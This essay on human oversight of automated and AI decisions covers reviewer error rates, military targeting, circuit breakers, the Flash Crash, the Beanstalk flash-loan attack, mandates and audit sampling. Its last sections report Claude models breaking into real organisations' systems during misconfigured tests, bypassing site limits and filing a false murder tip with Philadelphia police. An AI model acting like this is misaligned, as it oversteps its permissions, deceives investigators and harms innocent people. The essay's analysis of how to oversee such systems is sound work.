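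Simple arithmetic shows why a better system needs a better reviewer. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. The reviewers catch half of the mistakes but also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions. They fix 50 decisions and spoil 198, so the office ends up with 248 mistakes instead of 100. If the system had got 2,000 wrong, the same reviewers would have fixed 1,000 and spoiled 160. In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

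*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they overturn. As *e* falls, *d* has to rise or *f* has to fall. A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, and changes nothing except the time each case takes.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they often aren't. In the example with 100 mistakes, review spoils about four correct decisions for each mistake it fixes. Review would still be worth having if a missed mistake did more than about four times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision. This could easily be true of evictions if refusing to approve one only means that someone looks at the case again.

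The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more approvals are likely to resemble the hotel-review experiment and fewer the bird experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found that two popular fixes, showing people the AI's explanation and showing them how confident it was, made no significant difference. Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI did only the parts it was better at, looked more promising, but only three of the experiments had tried it.

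### Approving targets in war

Military targeting is the hardest case for approval because nobody can undo a wrong strike and commanders want to act quickly. The Straits Times describes systems that leave the final decision to people but vastly increase the number of possible targets. They can also shorten the "kill chain", the process of finding and attacking a target, from hours to minutes or even seconds. Armed forces seldom publish how long their officers spend on each target, and the best-known figures come from 2024.

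That year, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

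If the officers' account is right, the check was independent of the system but tested almost nothing. It could have caught a woman whom the system had mistaken for a militant, but not a man who shared a militant's name. If the army's account is right, its rules require independent information, and the value of the check depended on whether analysts had time to gather it.

American plans involve similar speeds. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. About 20 people using its AI-supported system had done work that took more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, though some would be easy decisions to dismiss a target.

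The harm done by a wrong strike is a strong reason to let people refuse strikes, even if they are often mistaken. When the target is an ammunition depot, planners may have days to compare satellite images with other intelligence, and approval can work well. An incoming missile leaves no such time, and wrongly holding fire can also kill people. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence units in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, although people were supervising the launchers. Much targeting falls between these extremes, where commanders could take longer to decide but fear that the enemy will act first.

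### A false sense of security

If reviewers often cannot do the job, a rule that requires them may do harm as well as fail to help. Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 such policies. It finds that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms without fixing them.

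A legislature might refuse to let courts use a risk tool that it suspects of bias. It may agree if the bill requires a judge to review each score, even though the tool is no less biased. The supplier and the agency can then blame the judge when something goes wrong. Green sees the Loomis ruling as a similar case. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS, including whether it treated minorities fairly, but allowed its use because it expected judges to exercise discretion.

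Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the proposal. The Volvo and Wharton results support requiring evidence, since common sense would probably not have predicted them.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. It is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe what those governments would have done without the rules. Some agencies might have adopted the same software without a reviewer, which would have left citizens worse off if reviewers catch even a few mistakes.

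### The moral crumple zone

The person who approves a decision also attracts the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information, and managers had known for weeks about trouble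 with the pipes where the accident began.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2023, after the article appeared, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, though its engineers had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever the computer was driving. Vasquez had looked at a phone shortly before the crash and bore some of the blame, but the Volvo study suggests that even an attentive driver might have reacted too late.

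A rule like that of Albania's Constitutional Court, which keeps officials responsible whatever software they use, could put them in the same position. The law could avoid this by also holding responsible whoever set the official's workload and chose the system.

### Where approval works

Approval works best when cases are few, the stakes are high and the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the AI system. A city that buys ambulances once every few years can spend a month on the decision. Its councillors can ignore the AI system's ranking for a day, ring other cities that use the ambulance they are considering and ask the crews to drive one.

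A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how separate evidence can help people judge a computer's advice. Its staff see a computer's risk score for each family when they decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. The study covered only one office, and its staff still followed some of the wrong scores, but they were experienced people doing their normal work.

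An office can create some of these conditions on purpose. Reviewers can write down their own decision before they see the system's, so that any disagreement is visible. In important cases, a second reviewer can work without seeing the recommendation, much as Article 14 requires two people to verify a face match separately. Managers can also treat a well-founded refusal as good work, even when it delays a case.

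All of this takes time, so an office that makes 80,000 decisions a day can do it for only a few of them. It could follow a simple rule, such as requiring approval for every eviction and every benefit cut above a certain sum. A rule based on consequences is safer than one based on the system's confidence, because a family facing eviction would still get a human reviewer even if the system wrongly rated the case as routine.

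## Delays, pauses and limits on volume

An office that can't find enough reviewers for a fast system can instead slow the system down in four ways. A circuit breaker halts an automated process when it crosses a set limit, such as when a benefits system has refused twice as many claims as usual by noon. With a timelock, a decision must wait before it takes effect, so a payment the system cancels on Monday doesn't stop until Friday. The office can also collect cases over a period and decide them in a batch. Finally, it can cap the number of decisions its system makes or the number of requests people send in.

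### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay pays if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of waiting:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

A decision is worth delaying for review when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *q* is the chance that review catches the mistake in time, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it and *C* is the cost of waiting, including the reviewers' pay. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city pay a contractor $1 million. If there is a 1% chance that the payment is a mistake and the city could never get the money back, and a 50% chance that review would catch the mistake in time, the delay is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $5,000. The city should wait only if waiting costs less than that. For a $50 parking refund, the same chances make a delay worth 25 cents.

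If nobody looks at the payment during the wait, *q* is zero and the delay is worth nothing. The same is true if reviewers look but cannot recognise a mistake, so delays do little to address the information gap. If the city could easily get the money back later, *L* is small and it may as well pay now.

A delay can pass this test and still be too long. The next table assumes that each day of waiting costs $1,000 and that reviewers find the obvious mistakes first.

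| Length of wait | Chance of catching a mistake | Expected saving | Cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30% | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 days | 45% | $4,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 3 days | 50% | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 6 days | 52% | $5,200 | $6,000 | −$800 |

Waiting three days saves the city more than it costs, but waiting two days is better, because the third day costs $1,000 and saves only $500.

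The formula also doesn't show who is harmed by a delay. A delay before granting a benefit hurts a claimant who can't pay the rent, while a delay before ending one costs the treasury a few more payments. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, even though some people who no longer qualified would be paid in the meantime. An office could follow the same principle by letting its system grant benefits at once but requiring a wait before ending them.

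### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The official account of this "Flash Crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the country's futures and securities regulators. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a future that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's total trading volume, regardless of price.

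That rule created a feedback loop. Fast trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analyzed the exchange's records of individual trades and found that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price. The E-Mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and offers to buy it shrank to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

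At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through, as the Institute for Financial Markets explains. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose from about 1,056 points to 1,097 in three minutes, according to testimony from the exchange's owner, CME Group. The mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery came from returning buyers.

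An average reader reads about 20 words in five seconds, so it is unlikely that anyone worked out what was wrong in that time. The pause probably helped by giving other traders' programs time to place buy orders. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such short pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening. But this was a single event, and when a pause begins with prices at their most extreme, they will often recover soon afterward anyway.

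The pause covered only the E-Mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Regulators then added circuit breakers for individual securities, which at first stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved 10% within five minutes. Other limits apply to the whole market. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day, and a fall of 20% stops it until the next day.

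A circuit breaker can also cause the rush to sell that it is meant to prevent. China introduced one in January 2016 that halted trading when shares fell by 5% and closed the market at 7%. Investors seem to have hurried to sell before the halt. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule.

A government office that wants a circuit breaker needs a number that changes when something goes wrong. A sudden doubling of refusals would trip the breaker, but a system that wrongly refuses a steady 1% of claimants every day never would. The office would also need a much longer pause than the exchange did, because its staff would have to read files before safely restarting the system.

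### The Beanstalk attack

A market crash can happen without anyone intending harm, but an attacker can look for a moment when a delay is missing, as happened to Beanstalk in April 2022. Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project on Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs. People who deposited money in it received votes on changes to its software, and the software carried out whatever they adopted.

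Voting normally took a week, but an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority adopt a proposal that had been public for one day. On 16 April an attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer the project's funds to the attacker. The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which need no collateral because the ledger cancels the whole transaction if the borrower doesn't repay the loan within it.

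In that single transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, passed and executed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Other holders had no chance to respond. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

Beanstalk already had a one-day delay between the proposal and the emergency vote, but nobody used it to stop the attack. The delay also came too early to reveal the most important fact, that someone was about to borrow a majority of the votes.

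A very short delay between acquiring votes and using them would have defeated the flash loans. Ethereum adds transactions to its ledger in blocks, at that time about every 13 seconds. If Beanstalk had counted only votes that people already held in an earlier block, the borrowed money would have carried no votes, because the attacker had to return it within one transaction. This protection would have worked even if every other holder had been asleep. Someone could still have bought a majority or borrowed one for longer, but only by putting money at risk.

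A timelock of, say, two days between the vote and its execution would also have helped. The attacker would have had to repay the loans before receiving any of the stolen funds, and holders would have had two days to notice that a proposal to take their money had passed. But noticing would have saved them only if they could cancel the proposal or withdraw their deposits in time. A timelock therefore needs someone to watch for bad decisions and some way to stop them.

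Governments have emergency procedures that skip the usual wait before a decision takes effect. If an AI system can both recommend a decision and classify it as urgent, it can in effect remove the wait for its own recommendations. An office can prevent this by giving someone else the power to declare an emergency.

### Taking decisions in batches

Stock exchanges usually process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose someone is offering 100 shares at $10 when public news makes them worth $10.05. Many traders see the news at once, but whoever's order arrives first gets the shares and gains $5. A lead of a millionth of a second is enough, so firms spend heavily on faster connections.

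Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blame this race on the design of the market. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and processes them together at a single price. In the example, all the traders who saw the news would bid in the same auction. They could win the shares only by offering more, so the price would rise towards $10.05. The seller would also usually have time to withdraw the old offer. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that if there are more orders at the final price than shares, the exchange divides the shares in proportion to the orders. Arriving first within the interval therefore brings no advantage.

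A uniform delay does less to offset an advantage in speed, because the fastest trader still arrives first. The American exchange IEX, for example, holds every incoming order for 350 millionths of a second.

Batching does not remove the advantage of speed completely, because the news may break just before an auction closes, when only the faster trader can still get an order in. *Libra* (2019) calculates the slower trader's chance of winning as

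½ × (*T* − *d*) ÷ *T*

where *T* is the length of the interval and *d* is how far behind the slower trader is. A trader who is one millisecond behind wins 25% of the time if the interval is two milliseconds, and 49.5% of the time if it is a tenth of a second. *Libra* sees the need for such long intervals as a drawback. In public administration, where a wait of a day or a month is often acceptable, it matters much less.

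Public offices create the same kind of race whenever they give out something scarce first come, first served. If a city opens a fund for home insulation and AI agents file thousands of applications within a minute, households without an agent may get nothing. The city could instead accept applications for a month and then choose among them by need or by lottery. American immigration officials do something similar with a popular visa for skilled workers, collecting registrations over a fixed period each March before selecting any.

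Batching also lets officials compare cases side by side and the public know when decisions are due. But it does not reduce the number of decisions to check. If a system decides 80,000 benefit claims a day and ten officials check them, announcing all the decisions at five o'clock leaves those officials with just as many to read.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

A cap on volume reduces the work, at least if it limits the total. arXiv, the largest online archive of preprints (papers that researchers share before peer review), introduced a limit on 1 October 2026, after AI had made papers much quicker to write. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and that the 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support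 requests. According to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), the site has between 150 and 300 moderators, so each had an average of about 135 to 270 papers to check that month.

arXiv's new rule lets each person submit at most two papers a month. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time (The Insider, 2026).

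Submissions to the preprint server rose to a record 42,152 in October despite the author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions might have risen faster without the cap, but one month is too short to tell.

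The total can rise even with a monthly cap on papers per person, because it equals the number of submitters multiplied by the average number of papers each submits, and the cap limits only the average. Suppose 9,000 people submit one paper a month and another 1,000 submit five, which makes 14,000 papers. A cap of two a month cuts this to 11,000. If AI then helps 4,000 new people write one paper a month each, the total reaches 15,000 with everyone still within the cap.

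Authors can also get around the cap by splitting submissions among themselves, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. A team of five could post ten joint papers a month.

The cap may still reduce the number of poor papers, which is what arXiv most needs. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If so, the number of poor papers would be a better measure of the cap's success than the total number of papers.

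arXiv would have to accept a fixed number of papers a month to limit the total, and make the rest wait. That would protect the moderators but delay careful researchers as well as careless ones. A council that receives thousands of AI-written objections to a building plan has a similar choice, but residents may have a legal right to object.

An office can more easily cap its own AI system, because it controls every copy, but the limit has to apply to all the copies together. If each copy may decide 100 cases a day, an office that goes from eight copies to 800 can raise its daily decisions from 800 to 80,000 without breaking the rule. A shared limit of 800 a day would match what ten officials can read at six minutes per case, but the office would give up most of the system's speed.

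### Would a rival without delays win?

The main objection to these devices is that they put whoever uses them at a disadvantage. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that military and cyber operations that wait for a person run at human speed, however fast the software is, so an adversary that removes the person can act far sooner. Some strategists worry about a wider "democracy speed gap", according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*. In January 2026, the Pentagon required the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release.

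The objection holds only if the faster side gains something at the slower side's expense and no one can impose the same delay on both. Much of government does not meet the first condition. A benefits office has no competitor, and a city that takes a month to choose ambulances loses nothing to a neighbour that chose in a minute, unless both want the same limited stock.

Speed is profitable in stock markets, and competition has made the race for it worse. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that when more fast traders entered, the profits from speed did not disappear, but firms had to be faster to earn them. A firm that slowed down alone would lose money to the rest, but regulators can slow every firm at once. America's market-wide circuit breakers apply to trading both on and off the exchanges, so no firm can get ahead by ignoring them.

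No such rule requires batch auctions, and the major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with them, though several European ones run periodic auctions alongside it. *How Much Screening Buys a Second* (2026) cites an estimate that races to trade first account for about 20% of trading volume in the shares of the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. It also cites the explanation by Budish and others that exchanges make money by selling speed. In this setting, the argument from competition supports a common rule rather than giving up on delay, since a regulator could bind all the exchanges in its country.

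Nobody can bind rival states in this way. They could agree to slow down together, but each would want to check that the other was complying. That is harder than counting missile silos by satellite, because an outsider can't see whether an officer spent ten minutes on a program's recommendation or none. A state that slows down alone therefore takes a real risk.

The size of the risk depends partly on how often the faster state makes mistakes. Enow argues that rushed systems without independent scrutiny often fail badly, and gives the example of false alarms in China's Covid-tracking apps. Slower democratic debate can reveal such problems before a system is in use. This is plausible, but a few examples cannot show that the slower side usually does better. Enow's example of successful deliberation, the EU's AI Act, is also awkward because its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply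 until December 2027.

### When waiting is the harm

In cyber defence, a delay can do damage even if no rival is racing to get ahead. Once a software flaw becomes public, attackers can use it until defenders repair it. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first known attack. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. An office that takes a week to review each repair will often finish after the attacks have begun.

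The condition for delay still applies, but the cost of waiting now includes the chance of an attack. Suppose the repair for a security flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million breakdown, and an hour's review has a 50% chance of catching the fault. The review is worth $5,000, as in the earlier example. If attackers have a 2% chance of breaking in during that hour and would do $1 million of damage, waiting costs $20,000, and the office should install the repair at once. If hardly anyone knows about the flaw and the chance is only 0.1%, waiting costs $1,000, and the office should review the repair first.

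The Cipher Brief makes a limited case for speed, accepting that people should make most defence decisions and that reviewers sometimes catch errors. But it offers much more evidence about how fast attackers have become than about how often automatic repairs go wrong.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was too late for the computers that had already installed it.

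CrowdStrike could have sent the update to 1% of those computers first and waited an hour. About 85,000 would still have crashed, but the company would probably have noticed and spared the rest. The other 99% would have gotten the update's protection an hour later. Many software companies release updates in stages like this, and CrowdStrike adopted the practice for such updates after the crash.

Defenders can also limit software to steps that are easy to undo. A program might disconnect a suspicious computer immediately but let a person decide whether to erase it. Even disconnection can be dangerous if the computer holds a hospital's patient records, so the hospital has to decide before an attack which machines the program may disconnect.

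## Mandates set in advance and review afterwards

A hospital can give a program a small mandate by deciding, before any cyberattack, which computers the program may disconnect. People can then work at their own pace, both when they set the mandate and when they review what the program did.

The housing department that lets an AI system approve repairs to public flats could work the same way. It sets a goal, such as fixing every broken boiler within two days, and limits, such as 5,000 euros per repair. The system then approves repairs without anyone supervising each one. Afterwards officials inspect some of them, correct any mistakes and tighten the limits if necessary. At the end of the year they renew the mandate or let it lapse, and they can revoke it sooner if the system does badly.

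Engineers call this supervisory control and use it when nobody can steer a machine in time. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth would see a rock too late. The rover's operators send it a plan, let it drive itself and study the results before sending another. This works because they can tell from photographs where the rover ended up. Governments often lack such clear evidence, but they have long given mandates to people who know more or act faster than they do.

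### A target that outsiders can check

Politicians who set interest rates would be tempted to cut them before an election and leave the inflation for later. Many democracies therefore leave the decision to a central bank and hold the bank to account afterwards. According to Rost, this usually means that the bank publishes minutes and gives press conferences, its leaders have to testify before the legislature, and politicians choose their successors.

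The British government, for example, gives the Bank of England a target of 2% inflation, and a committee of nine sets interest rates eight times a year to meet it. If inflation strays from the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write the finance minister an open letter explaining why.

Parliament can review a central bank's performance mainly because the inflation target is set in advance. Members who could never build a model of the economy can still compare the 2% target with the latest inflation figure, which comes from a separate statistics office. Without the target, they would have little to rely on but the governor's testimony.

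Even so, whether a central bank meets its inflation target is only limited evidence of how well it has done its job. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the miss was obvious, but energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it was hard to tell how much of it was the Bank of England's fault. A change in interest rates also takes a year or more to have its full effect, and by then the committee has made many other decisions. And a central bank can meet its target while something else goes wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, inflation was fairly low while commercial banks took the risks that later ruined some of them.

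That last weakness is probably the most serious for AI. If the housing department judges its system only by how quickly tenants get their boilers back, the system may choose cheap repairs that fail within a month. The department could also count repeat breakdowns, which would expose that shortcut but might not expose a different one.

Appointments are harder to carry over to AI. Rost writes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. This goes a little too far, because an office can switch to another model. But a governor who hopes for a second term has a reason to do well now, and there is little reason to think the prospect of being kept on would make software more careful. It may make the supplier more careful, since it wants to keep the contract.

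### Six months and one task

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could give one man, the dictator, almost complete power for up to six months. He had a particular task and was supposed to preserve the constitution, not change it. Rost gives the classic example of Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once.

A dictator's assigned task could limit his power as much as his term did. According to the historian Livy, the Romans made Lucius Manlius dictator in 363 BC only to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual they hoped would end a plague. Manlius started raising an army instead, and the tribunes, who could block other officials, made him resign. Livy wrote more than three centuries later, so the details may be legend, but the logic is sound. The task was so specific that anyone could see Manlius had exceeded it, and the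 tribunes had the power to act.

The limits failed once a dictator had an army that would follow him against Rome. Sulla took the city by force and became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Rost cites John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who fault emergency powers of this type for generally having stronger rules for handing over authority than for getting it back.

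An AI system can outlast its term without force if nobody else can do its work. If a housing department has dismissed everyone who used to approve repairs, nobody will be able to approve a boiler repair the day after the mandate ends, so the council will renew the mandate however badly the system has done. The department could avoid this by keeping a few people who can do the job and having them do it by hand for a week or two each year. This would cost money, and a council looking for savings would be tempted to cut it first.

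Modern legislatures set terms through sunset clauses, which end a law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the power, whereas without the clause its critics would need one to end it. This advantage can fade if renewal becomes a habit. After bombings in Birmingham in 1974, the British Parliament passed anti-terrorism powers that would lapse after six months, then kept renewing or re-enacting them for more than 25 years.

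Renewal is less likely to become a formality if the department first has to publish the system's error rate and the number of justified complaints. A mandate for an AI system should also lapse whenever the supplier replaces the model, even if its term has not ended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly accepts that evidence from the company's own tests that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

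### The yellow card

The tribunes could see that Manlius had gone beyond his task, but the limits of a mandate are rarely so obvious. The European Union has a procedure for disputes about such limits. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU should act only where its member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. When the European Commission proposes a law, each national parliament has two votes it can use to object that the proposal breaks this principle. If objections reach a third of all votes within eight weeks, they trigger a "yellow card", and the Commission must review the proposal, though it may still keep it.

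The first yellow card came in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike, known as Monti II. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member states' governments did not support it. Rost concludes that the card succeeded only because political conditions already favoured withdrawal. Two later cases support this conclusion. Parliaments reached the threshold again in 2013, over a European public prosecutor, and in 2016, over workers posted abroad, but the Commission kept both proposals.

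The most useful feature is that the Commission has to reconsider its proposal once enough parliaments object in time, whether or not it thinks the objections deserve attention. The weakness is that the Commission can then keep the proposal unchanged. A city could adopt a similar rule with a stronger effect. If a third of tenants' associations objected to a repair policy that the AI system proposed, the policy would have to wait for a council vote.

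Such a trigger still depends on the pace of proposals. A parliament can study one draft law in eight weeks, but if a system produced a hundred drafts in a week, the parliament would have the same eight weeks to study them all. People may also use the procedure for other purposes. Rost cites Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat, who found that the objections to Monti II were largely about whether the proposal was good rather than whether the EU should decide the matter.

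Rost expects a very capable system's mandate to keep growing even if nobody breaks a rule. Legislators who see it do well will vote to give it more tasks. In a crisis it may act beyond its powers, and if that goes well people will approve it afterwards. Public problems also overlap, so a system in charge of repairs could truthfully say that rents and building permits affect them. Rost proposes limits that are hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance and an independent body that decides where the mandate's boundary lies. Making limits hard to amend would also protect badly drawn ones.

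### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress did check the agencies to which it had given power, mostly by a method that its critics had overlooked. They were answering a common complaint that Congress hardly checked these agencies.

The critics were looking for what McCubbins and Schwartz called "police patrols", in which Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, for example through hearings and field visits, to find violations. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine an agency's decisions and to complain to the agency, the courts or Congress itself, and steps in when somebody does.

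McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, and they still miss many bad ones because they see only a sample. A complaint leads them to a decision that somebody objects to, and they earn some gratitude if they deal with it.

Alarms raised by the people affected also suit a fast system, because the number of people who might complain grows with the number of decisions. If the system refuses to repair a boiler, the tenant will know by the evening. But if it replaces a working boiler for 4,000 euros, neither the tenant nor the contractor has any reason to object. An alarm works only when those affected know about the decision, can tell it was wrong, and have the time and confidence to say so. People with lawyers are therefore likely to raise more alarms than others.

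Someone must also be accountable for responding to complaints. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software that spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across the year and demanded repayment of debts that many of them did not owe. Many people had complained by early 2017, but the government kept relying on averaging until November 2019. It later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

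### What a sample can find

Patrols are therefore most useful for faults that nobody complains about. Whether they find them depends on how common the faults are. Take the benefits system that decides 80,000 cases a day, and suppose that the ten officials now check 800 of them at random after the decisions have taken effect. If a fault occurs in a share *r* of decisions and the officials check *n*, the chance that they find at least one instance is

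1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *r* is the chance that a single file is free of the fault, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* files in the sample are free of it.

| How often the fault occurs | Instances per day | Chance that 800 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 200 decisions | 400 | 98% | about 600 |
| Once in 2,000 | 40 | 33% | about 6,000 |
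| Once in 20,000 | 4 | 4% | about 60,000 |
| Once in 80,000 | 1 | 1% | about 240,000 |

The officials will almost certainly find the most common fault on the first day. The rarest one occurs about once a day, and each instance has a one in a hundred chance of being sampled, so they will take 100 working days on average to find it. By then it will have affected about 100 people. That hardly matters if the fault is a misspelt name, but it matters a great deal if the system has wrongly reported a parent for abuse.

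A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the officials find nothing wrong in 800 files, they can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 3 in 800 decisions, which could still mean 300 a day. All these figures assume that the officials recognise the fault when they see it, but they may not if the information gap is wide.

The office can catch more of the serious faults by sampling unevenly, provided someone knows beforehand which decisions are serious. If 400 of the day's decisions cut off a family's whole income, the officials could check all of those and pick the other 400 files at random from the rest. They would then see every fault in those cases, while their chance of finding a fault that affects one in 200 of the remaining files would fall only from 98% to 87%.

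Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the problem on a much larger scale. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious. Random sampling would have been impractical, because if each incident filled one transcript, reviewers would have needed to read about 250 million transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four.

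### A false tip in Philadelphia

In another case, nobody at Anthropic noticed for ten weeks that a model had filled in a police tip form as if it were a possible witness. On 18 July 2026, the company had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

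Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

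Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, but the review isn't why the impact was small. If the tip had not gone to spam, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead, or questioned an innocent person, before anyone at the company reviewed the case.

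The police could not raise the alarm because they had no way of knowing that software had written the tip. Only Anthropic could have caught the mistake, and its review came late. On the day the company published its report, American officials said that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The rule should shorten delays like the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police, but it can help only after a company has noticed the incident.

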